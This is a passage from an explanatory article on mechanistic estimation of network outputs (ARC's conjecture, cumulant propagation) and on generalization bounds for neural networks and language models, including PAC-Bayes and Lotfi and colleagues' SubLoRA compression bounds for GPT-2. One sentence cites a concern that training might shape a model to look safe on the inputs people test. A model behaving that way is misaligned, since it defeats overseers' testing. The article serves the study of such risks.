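The right-hand side is the average squared error from sampling $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs, and $G$ may take no more time than running the network on those inputs, up to a constant factor. $G$ must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, $G$ must work from the network's structure and not rely on untested inputs behaving like tested ones.

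ARC gives the example of a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, when a simple argument would suggest 50%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If the output depends on only ten of the bits, an estimator given an explanation that identifies them can check all 1,024 of their settings instead. ARC expects that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would beat sampling by a wide margin on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

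The conjecture would have little practical use if nobody could find the explanations. ARC therefore has a second version, in which an algorithm tracks the network throughout training and builds the explanation in parallel, using about as much computation as the training itself.

### Cumulant propagation in random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, published in May 2026 by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at ARC, describes the method behind their estimates for random networks with Gaussian inputs. The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate between multiplying their input by a matrix and applying a simple function to each unit.

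Suppose a single unit receives a standard Gaussian input $z$ and outputs $z$ when it is positive and 0 otherwise. A textbook calculation gives its average output as $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. Averaging 100 random runs would estimate this average with a typical error of about 0.06.

Cumulant propagation extends this kind of calculation to a whole network. Cumulants are numbers that summarize a distribution. First-order cumulants are the means, second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs. At each matrix multiplication, it calculates the new cumulants exactly from the old ones. At each activation function (the simple function applied to every unit), it replaces the function with a truncated series of polynomials and calculates approximate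 cumulants. It tracks cumulants only up to a chosen order $K$, and its final estimate is the means at the last layer.

One run of a network with $n$ units in each layer takes roughly $n^2$ operations per layer. Sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a mean squared error of about $\varepsilon^2$. Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, which is faster by a factor of $n$. The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and a small enough error target.

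They also tested networks with 256 units per layer and the more common activation function from the single-unit example. The best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling once $K$ reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because, as ARC explains, the researchers made no serious attempt to optimize them for hardware.

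The advantage was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last activation function so that its output depended only on whether its input exceeded 3. Their algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 random runs and had a relative error below 30% on events with a probability of about one in 570,000. That many random runs would almost always produce no such event.

These estimates come with a weaker guarantee than the bounds of Gross and colleagues. The theorem limits the average squared error over random choices of weights, up to an unspecified constant, so the estimate for any particular network could be too high or too low by an unknown amount. But the algorithm doesn't have to assume that all the neglected terms combine in the worst possible way, an assumption that made the shortest proofs so loose. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing such worst-case assumptions with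 heuristic ones about typical cases.

Depth remains a problem even for random networks. ARC acknowledges that its methods "break down as the depth grows," and in 2026 it opened a contest with AIcrowd to improve on them. The contest allowed any method, including sampling. The first phase used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, and the second used networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

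Reports from contestants suggest that sampling did better than analytic methods on the narrow, deep networks. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes an improved form of sampling that was 2.2 times as good as ordinary sampling with the same computation. Its developers had spent most of their effort on analytic methods and concluded that this was a mistake. *A technique census of Phase 1*, another contestant's survey, describes a method that tracked covariances with certified arithmetic and was 340 times worse than sampling. On the wider, shallower networks, *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, reports ranking about tenth with third-order cumulant propagation. This fits a conjecture by Wu and colleagues that the error grows with the ratio of depth to width, which was one-eighth as large in the second phase.

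### From random networks to trained models and real text

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the high-order cumulants it drops are usually unimportant. Training can make some of them important, and the algorithm would then need a way to identify which to keep. ARC hopes that an explanation built up during training could identify these, but has not yet shown how to do this for a language model.

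With real text, $D$ is also unknown. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by an ARC researcher, proposes using samples only to learn about the data, while still analyzing the model's structure. This is because training might have shaped the model to look safe on the inputs people test, whereas nobody optimized the process behind the data to fool them.

In the simplest case, the inputs are numbers from a Gaussian with a known variance and an unknown mean. We can estimate the mean from samples and then calculate the model's average output over the resulting Gaussian. This can be more accurate than averaging the model's outputs on the same samples. But it depends on knowing that the inputs are Gaussian, and human text has no comparably simple description. According to the account, ARC has spent very little time on this part of the problem.

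### Proof length as a measure of understanding

A short proof may be worth having for what it reveals about the network, even when sampling gives a better estimate. Gross and colleagues see compact proofs mainly as a way to measure how well someone understands a model. A correct and detailed explanation of the model should allow a short proof of a tight bound.

One way to measure how much understanding a proof uses is to count the free numbers it leaves unexplained. Brute force treats the network as an arbitrary table with 64 output scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, which is 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof leaves about 2¹⁴, and the sub-cubic proofs leave 2¹² or 2¹³. Shorter proofs tend to leave fewer numbers unexplained, and so use more understanding. Across all the proofs, more understanding goes with weaker bounds, because those proofs also simplify more. But within a single type of proof, the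 bounds are tighter for networks that match the explanation more closely.

Length is an imperfect measure, because much of the saving can come from facts about the architecture. The cubic proof reduces the work from 2⁴⁷ to 2²⁵ operations, mainly by using a property that every one-layer transformer of this kind has, whatever its weights. The sub-cubic proofs use far more of what Gross and colleagues learned about these particular networks, but they only reduce the work further to 2²¹. It is fairer to compare proofs for the same architecture, and to consider tightness as well as length.

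ARC does not expect its explanations to help people understand a network. An explanation could be as large and as hard to read as the network itself, as long as an algorithm can use it. Gross and colleagues want explanations that people can follow, so a compact proof about a corpus could be useful to them even if someone had already computed the model's exact loss. Their proofs for the number-comparing networks confirmed and sharpened an explanation they had already found by inspecting the weights, but did not lead to qualitatively new insights.

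## How can a finite sample guarantee anything about unseen text?

A guarantee about new human text has to start from a sample of existing text. A pollster can estimate the views of millions of people by questioning a random thousand. Similarly, a random sample of documents can bound a model's average loss on all the text that the same process that produced them might produce, provided that nobody used those documents to choose the model. Training does use its documents to choose the model, so bounds for language models have to correct for this.

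### A model fixed before the sample

Suppose someone fixes a model $h$ and then draws $m$ documents independently from the text distribution. The loss on each document lies in a range of width $\Delta$. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average loss on the sample is misleadingly low. For any $t > 0$,

$$\Pr\big[R(h) \ge \hat R(h) + t\big] \le e^{-2mt^2/\Delta^2}$$

The sample average $\hat R(h)$ is random. The textbook *Machine Learning* (2025) stresses that the population risk $R(h)$ is an unknown but fixed number.

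To get a margin, we set the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solve for $t$, which gives

$$t = \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where the logarithm is natural. The chance that the population risk exceeds the sample average by this margin or more is at most $\delta$. For 10,000 examples, a loss between 0 and 1, and $\delta = 0.01$, the margin is $\sqrt{4.605/20{,}000}$, or about 0.015. A model that gets 20% of the examples wrong therefore has a true error rate of at most 21.5%, with 99% confidence. Neither the number of possible documents nor the number of parameters in the model appears in the formula. The margin shrinks slowly, though, and halving it takes four times as many examples. The formula also needs a finite $\Delta$, which NLL lacks until prediction smoothing supplies one.

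When the loss only counts errors, an exact calculation gives a tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, treats each example as the toss of a biased coin and calculates which biases are compatible with the number of errors. For a weather forecaster with 38 errors in 100 forecasts, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 90% confidence interval of 26% to 50% for the true error rate, and the exact calculation gives 30% to 47%. The difference is largest when the error rate is near zero. For a model with no errors on 10,000 examples, the exact calculation bounds the true error rate by $\log(1/\delta)/m$, or about 0.05%, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 1.5%.

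### What goes wrong when the sample picks the model

Suppose 10,000 models answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, so each has a true error rate of 50%. On a sample of 10,000 questions, each model has about a 0.1% chance of an error rate below 48.5%, so about 12 of them will score below that by chance. Someone who picks the best model and applies Hoeffding's inequality to it will usually conclude, wrongly, that its true error rate is below 50%.

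Neural networks can do this on a much larger scale. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) describes experiments in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels on training images with random ones. The networks still reached a training error of almost zero. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, any network will get at least about 90% of new random labels wrong, but Hoeffding's inequality, wrongly applied to the training images, would certify an error rate below 1%.

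The inequality does not apply here because it requires the losses on different examples to be independent. After training, the loss on one document depends on the model, which depends on all the other documents.

### Dividing the chance of failure among the models

We fix this by proving a bound for every model that training might produce, before looking at the sample. If there are $N$ candidates, we can apply Hoeffding's inequality to each one with a failure probability of $\delta/N$. The chance that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is $\delta$. This step, called the union bound, makes no assumption about how the failures are related.

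The margin now contains $\log N + \log(1/\delta)$ in place of $\log(1/\delta)$. With a million candidates and the same 10,000 examples, it only doubles, from 0.015 to 0.030, because $N$ enters through its logarithm.

The candidates don't have to receive equal shares of $\delta$. Before seeing the sample, we can give each model $h$ a weight $P(h)$, as long as the weights add up to at most one, and allow its bound to fail with probability $\delta P(h)$. Lotfi and colleagues prove the resulting bound in their 2023 paper by choosing a separate margin $t(h)$ for each model so that

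$$e^{-2m\,t(h)^2/\Delta^2} = \delta P(h)$$

Solving for the margin gives

$$t(h) = \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(h)} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2m}}$$

By the union bound, the chance that any model's risk exceeds its sample average by more than its own margin is at most

$$\sum_h \delta P(h) \le \delta$$

So there is at least a $1-\delta$ chance that every model satisfies

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + t(h)$$

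The inequality holds for all the models at once, so it holds for the one that training returns, however training found it. The larger a model's weight, the narrower its margin.

The weights are usually called the prior, but they don't have to express anyone's beliefs. A poor choice makes the bound looser but not false. If the 100 forecasts in Langford's weather example were training data and the rule "never rain" had a prior weight of 0.1, the exact interval for the rule's error rate would widen from 30–47% to 26–51%.

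The union bound can be looser than necessary. If all the candidates made identical predictions, they would all fail together, and the margin for a single model would be enough. But Langford constructs learning problems in which the bound is almost as tight as possible, so improving it much requires further information about the models or the data.

### From codes to prior weights

A language model has far too many possible settings to list each one with a weight, but a code can supply the weights automatically. The code must be prefix-free, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another. For example, the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 form a prefix-free code, so a decoder reading a stream of them can always tell where each one ends.

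If a codeword has $L(h)$ bits, we can set $P(h) = 2^{-L(h)}$. These weights never add up to more than one, a fact known as Kraft's inequality. If we toss a fair coin forever and write down the results as bits, the chance that the sequence begins with a particular codeword of $L$ bits is $2^{-L}$. The sequence can't begin with two different codewords, since one would then be the beginning of the other, so these chances add up to at most one. For the four codewords above, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.

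With these weights, $\log(1/P(h)) = L(h)\log 2$, so each bit adds about 0.69 to the numerator of the bound. Suppose a model has a 1,000-bit code and someone trained it on the same 10,000 examples used to compute the bound. For a loss between 0 and 1 and $\delta = 0.01$, the margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1{,}000\times 0.693 + 4.605}{20{,}000}} \approx 0.187$$

That is about 12 times the margin for a model fixed in advance. If the model makes no errors on the sample, the sharper calculation for error counts gives a bound of about 0.070.

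The formula gives a margin below 1 only if the model is severely compressed. Its code must have fewer than about 2.9 bits per example, or 28,800 bits for 10,000 examples. A network with just 1,000 weights, each stored as a 32-bit number, exceeds this limit at 32,000 bits.

A computer file is not automatically prefix-free, since one file can be the beginning of another. The code must therefore also convey where the file ends. In the formula that Lotfi and colleagues use, a file of $C(h)$ bits satisfies

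$$\log\frac{1}{P(h)} \le C(h)\log 2 + 2\log C(h)$$

For 1,000 bits, the last term adds the equivalent of about 20 bits and raises the margin from 0.187 to 0.189. Choices made during training also add bits if they depend on the data. For example, trying 1,000 training settings and keeping the best adds about 10 bits to record which one was chosen.

A model's Kolmogorov complexity, $K(h)$, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Lotfi and colleagues start from the Solomonoff prior, which gives each model a weight based on $2^{-K(h)}$. No algorithm can compute $K(h)$ in general, but an upper limit is enough, because using a larger value only widens the bound's margin. Any working code gives an upper limit, because a program can store the model's codeword and decode it. The decoder and the network's architecture are fixed beforehand, so they add nothing to the length. One can also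 leave out Kolmogorov complexity and define the weights directly from the code, as Finzi and colleagues do.

### PAC-Bayes bounds for distributions over models

Giving each model $h$ its own prior probability $P(h)$ works when there are countably many models. If a network's parameters can take any real value, an ordinary prior such as a Gaussian gives each setting a probability of zero, so $\log(1/P(h))$ is infinite. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this problem by bounding the average performance of models drawn from a distribution. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", and "Bayes" refers to the use of a prior.

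Let $P$ be the prior and $Q$ a second distribution, chosen after seeing the sample. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is the average of $\log(Q(h)/P(h))$ over models drawn from $Q$. It measures how far $Q$ has moved from the prior. For a loss between 0 and 1, a version of the theorem in Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

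$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[R(h)] \le \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\hat R(h)] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \log(m/\delta) + 2}{2m-1}}$$

If $Q$ puts all its weight on one model, the divergence is $\log(1/P(h))$, and the result is almost the same as before. The bound improves when $Q$ spreads its weight over many models that do equally well. Suppose there are $2^{900}$ such models, each with a 1,000-bit code. Specifying one of them takes 1,000 bits, but 900 of those only specify an arbitrary choice within the group. If $Q$ is uniform over the group, the divergence is only 100 bits. With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.01$, the margin falls from 0.188 to 0.065.

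In a neural network, such a group might be all the settings close to the trained weights, if small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. The guarantee then covers the average over the group, or equivalently a predictor that draws a new network from $Q$ for every input. It does not directly cover the single trained network that people normally use. Partly for this reason, the 2023 bounds for language models go back to the simpler version, which assigns weights to individual models.

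### The first informative bounds for neural networks

Early bounds for neural networks depended on the size of the whole family of networks an architecture could produce. One measure of that size, the VC dimension, is usually at least as large as the number of parameters, so the bound is vacuous unless there are at least as many examples as parameters. Dziugaite and Roy point out that for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, 72 units in the first layer are enough to make the bound vacuous.

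In the experiments with random labels, a bound that depends only on the architecture, the number of examples and the training error is the same for the network trained on real labels and the one trained on random labels. The second network can do no better than guessing on new examples, so a bound that holds for it must be no better than guessing, which makes it uninformative for the first network too. An informative bound has to depend on something that differs between the two trained networks.

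Dziugaite and Roy used PAC-Bayes to get such a bound. They started from a trained network, replaced each weight with a Gaussian distribution, and adjusted the centres and widths to make the bound as low as possible. On a two-class version of MNIST, they obtained bounds of 16% to 22% on the error rate, where guessing would give 50%. They trained the networks on only tens of thousands of images, though some had millions of parameters.

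Later work used compression. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) compressed a network for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and obtained a bound of 96.5% on its error rate. Random guessing would have an error rate of 99.9%, so the bound was informative, though the paper calls it "far from tight".

In a 2022 paper, Lotfi and colleagues compressed image networks further. They trained only a small set of numbers, which a random matrix converts into changes to all the network's weights. The matrix is fixed in advance, so it adds no bits to the compressed network. They rounded the trained numbers to a few levels and gave the most common levels the shortest codes. Their best MNIST network compressed to 0.38 kilobytes, about 3,000 bits, and had an error bound of 11.6%. The bounds were 58.2% for CIFAR-10 and 93.5% for ImageNet.

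### Held-out test sets give much tighter bounds

Another way to estimate how well a model performs is to set aside some data before training and test the model on it afterwards. Because the model does not depend on the test data, Hoeffding's inequality applies directly. A held-out set of 66 examples would give the same margin, 0.187, as the compression bound gave for the 1,000-bit model trained on 10,000 examples.

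Real networks show the same pattern. Dziugaite and Roy's upper bounds on error were 16% to 22%, while held-out images gave about 3%. PAC-Bayes bounds have improved since then, but *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes the best ones for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from a held-out set.

Some published PAC-Bayes bounds are much closer to the test error. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) reports an MNIST bound of 2.79% for networks with a test error of about 2%, but the prior was built from part of the training data. The researchers trained a network on that part and centred the prior on that network. They then adjusted the network and computed the bound using the rest of the data, which is legitimate because the rest had no influence on the prior.

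Lotfi and colleagues tried this too and found much lower bounds than with a prior set without data:

| Images | Guessing | Prior set without data | Prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

They also found that this was because almost all the learning took place in the first stage, which built the prior. The second stage changed the network so little that the divergence was close to zero, leaving a bound that was essentially Hoeffding's inequality applied to held-out data.

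If so, one might as well skip the second stage and test the first network directly. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) compares the two approaches on 11 published results, and the plain test bound was tighter in ten. For a 13-layer network on CIFAR-10, for example, the PAC-Bayes bound was 21.3% and the test bound 19.7%, against a measured error of 19.1%.

### What a training-set bound adds

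One advantage of computing a bound from the training data is that no data has to be set aside. Langford notes that for some learning problems, adding the held-out examples to the training set would cut the true error rate from 50% to zero. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021) expresses the hope that PAC-Bayes bounds could make held-out sets unnecessary.

The evidence for this advantage is mixed, even with little data. In artificial problems with small samples, *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) found that PAC-Bayes bounds could compete with an approximate test-set bound but were looser than the exact binomial one. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) reports more favourable results for language models that assess other text. It varies the share of the data held out from 0.1% to 50%. On two of the smaller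 benchmarks, PAC-Bayes bounds were lower than held-out bounds by up to 0.27 and 0.24 when the held-out share was small. Held-out bounds became tighter than PAC-Bayes bounds once the share reached about 10%, or about 1% on another benchmark.

Saving training data is hardly a reason to use a compression bound when pretraining a language model on billions of tokens. Holding out 10,000 documents would remove only about 0.1% of OpenWebText and would give a margin of 0.015 on the error rate.

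A training-set bound also covers every model at once, so people can search as widely as they like before choosing one. For example, in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) first train a large set of parameters to solve problems, then train a far more compressed model to imitate the result. Only the compressed model's description enters the bound, however much capacity the search used.

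A held-out set loses its simple guarantee when people use it repeatedly to choose between models, but the same union bound can restore a guarantee. If a developer compares 1,000 models, all fixed before the test, on 10,000 held-out examples and picks the best, the margin rises only from 0.015 to 0.024. The union bound also works when each choice depends on earlier test results. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies it to AI agents that run machine-learning experiments and repeatedly check a validation set. If all the information the final model draws from that set fits in a short message, the length of the message limits the overfitting. Covering many models is therefore an advantage of training-set bounds, but held-out sets can also cover thousands of choices with only a small increase in the margin.

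Compression bounds arguably help explain why a model generalizes, whereas a test set can only show that it does. If a trained model fits a large sample well and has a short description, a compression bound implies that it will also do well on new data, because there are too few short descriptions for one of them to fit that sample by luck.

Lotfi and colleagues support this with experiments on CIFAR-10. When they shuffled the labels, a network needed a code longer than the training data to fit them, and every bound rose to 100%. They also compared convolutional networks, which look for local patterns in an image, with networks that ignore how the pixels are arranged. The convolutional networks were more compressible and had better bounds on normal images, but shuffling the pixels removed that advantage. The bounds therefore depend on structure in the data, which a parameter count cannot measure.

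Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, dispute that this explains generalization. They split the 2022 bounds into the description length and the compressed network's training error, and varied the number of training images. On both MNIST and the much harder CIFAR-10, the description length hardly changed as the sample grew. Most of the bound came from the training error, which was large and rose towards the compressed network's test error. Ordinary networks, by contrast, often have a training error near zero. Zhang and Louis conclude that the bound may reflect how well the compression works more than why the original network generalizes.

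This objection is strong where compression makes a model much worse. The theorem then explains why the compressed model does about as well on new data as on its sample, but it doesn't explain why the original network would. The objection doesn't undo the result with shuffled labels, where a model could not both fit well and have a short code. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds favour smaller networks, although larger ones tend to generalize better. They claim only that compressible models generalize, which leaves open whether other models can too.

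In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) try to measure the complexity of the original network without compressing its weights. They divide the training data into blocks and use a network trained on the earlier blocks to predict the labels in the next one. The "prequential regret" is the total loss from these predictions minus the final network's loss on all the training data. They prove that, under certain conditions, the expected regret is at least the expected description length of the trained parameters. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalization gap.

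That correlation is partly to be expected. Each block is new to the network that predicts it, so the regret already compares loss on unseen data with loss on training data, much like a series of held-out tests during training. This makes the regret a useful measure of generalization, but it makes the correlation weaker evidence that short descriptions cause generalization.

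## How did document-level bounds first become informative for language models?

In December 2023, Lotfi and colleagues posted the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models, which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. Their main result was a bound of 12.12 bits per token for a heavily compressed GPT-2, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing. This bound limits the loss on whole new documents. Later bounds are much tighter, but they limit the tokenwise risk instead. In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues reached 7.61 bits per token for a GPT-2 compressed only by rounding its weights after training, and *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) reports the tightest bounds so far for models with about a billion parameters.

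The compression bound needs independent data points, a loss with a finite range and a model with a short description. But in language modeling, the tokens in a text depend on one another, NLL has no maximum, and GPT-2's weights take up hundreds of megabytes.

### Whole documents as data points

The word after "United" is very often "States", so two neighbouring tokens provide less information than two independent draws would. Lotfi and colleagues avoid the problem of dependence between tokens by treating each document as a single data point, whose loss is its average NLL in bits per token. Tokens within a document can depend on each other in any way, as long as the documents are independent draws from the text distribution.

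OpenWebText has 8,013,769 documents, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, and about 9.04 billion GPT-2 tokens, according to Hugging Face's *OpenWebText* page. The average document is about 1,130 tokens long, so counting documents instead of tokens gives about 1,130 times fewer data points. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of data points, it becomes about 34 times as wide for the same model.

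Web pages are not necessarily independent, because sites copy each other. If every page in the corpus appeared 100 times, there would be only about 80,000 separate documents, and the margin should be ten times as wide as the formula gives. OpenWebText reduces this problem by leaving out pages whose five-token sequences overlap too much with those of other pages. It also leaves out pages that are not in English or have fewer than 128 tokens. The bound applies to new pages that would pass the same filters.

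### Capping the loss with prediction smoothing

Prediction smoothing gives NLL a maximum by mixing the model's probabilities with a uniform guess. If $p_\theta$ is the original model, $x_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before position $i$, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1, the smoothed model is

$$p_h(x_i\mid x_{<i}) = (1-\alpha)\,p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i}) + \frac{\alpha}{V}$$

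No token now has a probability below $\alpha/V$ or above $1-\alpha+\alpha/V$. The range of the loss is the logarithm of the ratio between these two limits:

$$\Delta = \log_2\frac{1-\alpha+\alpha/V}{\alpha/V} = \log_2\left(1+\frac{(1-\alpha)V}{\alpha}\right)$$

With GPT-2's vocabulary and $\alpha = 0.1$, smoothing raises a probability of one in a billion to about one in 500,000, and the loss on that token drops from 30 bits to about 19. A document's loss is an average of token losses, so its range doesn't depend on the document's length.

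Smoothing makes good predictions slightly worse because it takes a share $\alpha$ of the probability and spreads it over the whole vocabulary. This raises the loss by at most $\log_2\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$ bits per token. A small $\alpha$ hardly affects the predictions but leaves the loss with a wide range $\Delta$. The bound multiplies $\Delta$ by a factor that depends on the model's description length and the number of documents. For example, this factor is 0.1 for a model trained on OpenWebText with a description length of about 230,000 bits.

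| α | Range Δ (bits) | Margin, 0.1 × Δ | Largest loss from smoothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 25.6 | 2.56 | 0.001 | 2.56 |
| 0.01 | 22.2 | 2.22 | 0.015 | 2.24 |
| 0.1 | 18.8 | 1.88 | 0.15 | 2.03 |
| 0.5 | 15.6 | 1.56 | 1.00 | 2.56 |

By calculus, the total is lowest when $\alpha$ roughly equals the factor, so models with longer codes need more smoothing. Lotfi and colleagues tried a grid of values and kept the one that gave the lowest bound. At $\alpha = 1$, the range is zero and every model guesses uniformly, with a loss of 15.62 bits.

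### Replacing the full corpus with 10,000 documents

The bound starts from the model's average loss on all the training documents. Because Lotfi and colleagues ran the model on only $n = 10{,}000$ of them, chosen at random, the bound needs a second margin:

$$R(h) \le \hat R_n(h) + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(h)}+\log\frac{1}{\delta_1}}{2m}} + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{\delta_2}}{2n}}$$

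Here $\hat R_n(h)$ is the average loss on the chosen documents, $P(h)$ is the model's prior weight and $m$ is the number of documents in the whole corpus. The first square root accounts for generalizing from the corpus to new documents, and the second accounts for estimating the loss on the corpus from the 10,000 chosen documents. The chance that either step fails is at most $\delta_1+\delta_2$.

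The description length appears only in the first square root. The model depends on all the documents because it was trained on them, so the bound has to allow for every model that training might have produced. The 10,000 documents are chosen at random after training, so the choice doesn't affect the model, and Hoeffding's inequality is enough on its own for that step.

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta_2 = 0.05$, the second margin is about 0.23 bits per token. Using 100,000 documents would cut it to 0.07. Giving nearly all of the total chance of failure to $\delta_2$ can also keep that total at 5% and hardly loosens the bound. Lotfi and colleagues do this in their 2024 paper by splitting the total in the ratio of $m$ to $n$. For these numbers of documents, $\delta_1$ would be about 0.00006, which affects the bound as much as adding 14 bits to the model's code.

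### SubLoRA

The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million parameters. Even at one bit per parameter, the code would have about 15 bits for every document in OpenWebText. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the first margin alone would then be about 44 bits per token, nearly three times the loss from uniform guessing. Storing the weights more efficiently can't reduce the margin enough, so Lotfi and colleagues changed how the network trains. Their method, SubLoRA, trains only a short list of numbers and derives all the weights from it.

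The network starts from random weights. A computer can regenerate these from a seed, a single number that sets off its random-number generator, so the code does not have to include them. Training then changes some of the weight matrices using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a technique that people normally use to adjust a model that is already trained. LoRA leaves the starting matrix $W_0$ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

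$$W = W_0 + AB$$

A typical square matrix in GPT-2 small has 768 rows and 768 columns, or 589,824 entries. If $A$ has 4 columns and $B$ has 4 rows, together they have only 6,144 entries. Lotfi and colleagues applied this method to the attention layers and to the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into a score for each token. The rest of the network kept its random starting values.

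The entries of $A$ and $B$ for all these layers still add up to too many numbers. SubLoRA therefore generates them from a much shorter list $w$, by multiplying it by a random matrix $P$ that stays fixed during training. If $\theta_0$ stands for all the starting weights, the trained network is

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \mathrm{LoRA}(Pw)$$

where LoRA(·) means sorting the numbers into the matrices $A$ and $B$ and multiplying them. Training adjusts only $w$. In the 2022 work on image networks, the random matrix acted directly on the weights, and SubLoRA puts the low-rank step in between.

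$P$ could be too large to store in memory. If the LoRA matrices have a million entries and $w$ has 10,000, then $P$ has 10 billion. SubLoRA builds $P$ from two random matrices with 100,000 entries each, so that every entry of $P$ is the product of one entry from each. These smaller matrices also come from a seed, so the code doesn't get longer as $P$ gets larger.

After training, the method rounds each number in $w$ to one of a few levels and stores the result using arithmetic coding, a standard compression method that spends close to $\log_2(1/q)$ bits on a level that occurs with frequency $q$. For example, four levels with frequencies of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 take 1.75 bits per number on average, compared with 2 bits if every level had a code of the same length. A decoder rebuilds the network by reading $w$, regenerating the random parts from their seeds and multiplying everything out.

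### The results for GPT-2

For GPT-2 small, SubLoRA gave a bound of 12.12 bits per token, compared with 13.09 for LoRA alone, without the random matrix $P$. The bound for an ordinary GPT-2 small was 70.76. Heavier smoothing could have lowered it to 15.62, but only by making the model assign equal probability to every token.

The best bound on the error rate of the model's top prediction was 96.41%, which guarantees that the model picks the right next token at least 3.59% of the time. Uniform guessing would be right 0.002% of the time, but it is a very weak baseline. "The" makes up roughly one word in twenty of ordinary English, so a program that always predicted "the" would be right about as often as the bound guarantees for the model.

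The bounds that Lotfi and colleagues computed for networks with 124 million to 849 million parameters were all non-vacuous, at around 12 bits per token. With SubLoRA, the length of $w$ is a free choice, so a bigger network does not need a longer code. Making the network almost seven times as large therefore does not by itself increase the margin.

Lotfi and colleagues also tested whether the bounds depend on word order. They randomly shuffled the tokens in each training sequence, which keeps the same tokens together but removes their order. All the bounds got worse. The bound on the top prediction became vacuous, but the bound on bits per token stayed below the guessing threshold, and so did the one for having the right token among the model's top 100 predictions. The researchers suggest that a model can still predict which tokens are likely to appear somewhere in a shuffled text, even though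 it can't predict which comes next. So a model can have a non-vacuous bound on bits per token without learning any grammar.

### A fairly tight bound for a poor model

The compressed GPT-2 had a loss of 10.53 bits per token on held-out text. The bound of 12.12 is only 1.59 bits higher, so it is reasonably tight for that model. But the compressed model predicts text much worse than an ordinary GPT-2 small, which has a held-out loss of 4.35 bits per token and so gives the actual next token about 70 times as much probability, in the geometric mean.

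These figures also show roughly how extreme the compression was. If the compressed model's training loss was also about 10.53 and $\alpha$ was about 0.1, the description length accounts for about 1.36 bits of the margin after subtracting 0.23 bits for the subsampling. That corresponds to a code of roughly 120,000 bits (15 kilobytes), or about one bit per thousand parameters. A code of that size could hold 25,000 numbers at about five bits each.

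Finzi and colleagues, a group that includes some of the same researchers, later wrote that compression this severe "cripples model performance". For example, a sample of the model's text that Lotfi and colleagues published in 2024 begins "th he the startedt at its, the a more be power and- by." In contrast, the same paper's sample from a GPT-2 whose weights were only rounded reads like a passable news report about a medical study.

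The small number of documents forces this choice. If the code grew from 120,000 to 12 million bits, which is still only a tenth of a bit per parameter, the margin from the description length would grow tenfold, to more than 13 bits. The bound would then be vacuous even if the model predicted text as well as an ordinary GPT-2. SubLoRA also has to be in place from the start of training, so it can't provide a bound for a model already trained in the usual way.

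A held-out test gives a much tighter bound for the ordinary model. With 10,000 documents that played no part in training and a model smoothed with $\alpha = 0.01$, the margin is about 0.27 bits, and smoothing adds at most 0.015. If the model's loss on those documents is 4.35 bits per token, its expected loss on new documents is at most 4.64, with 95% confidence.

### Do the bounds refute memorization?

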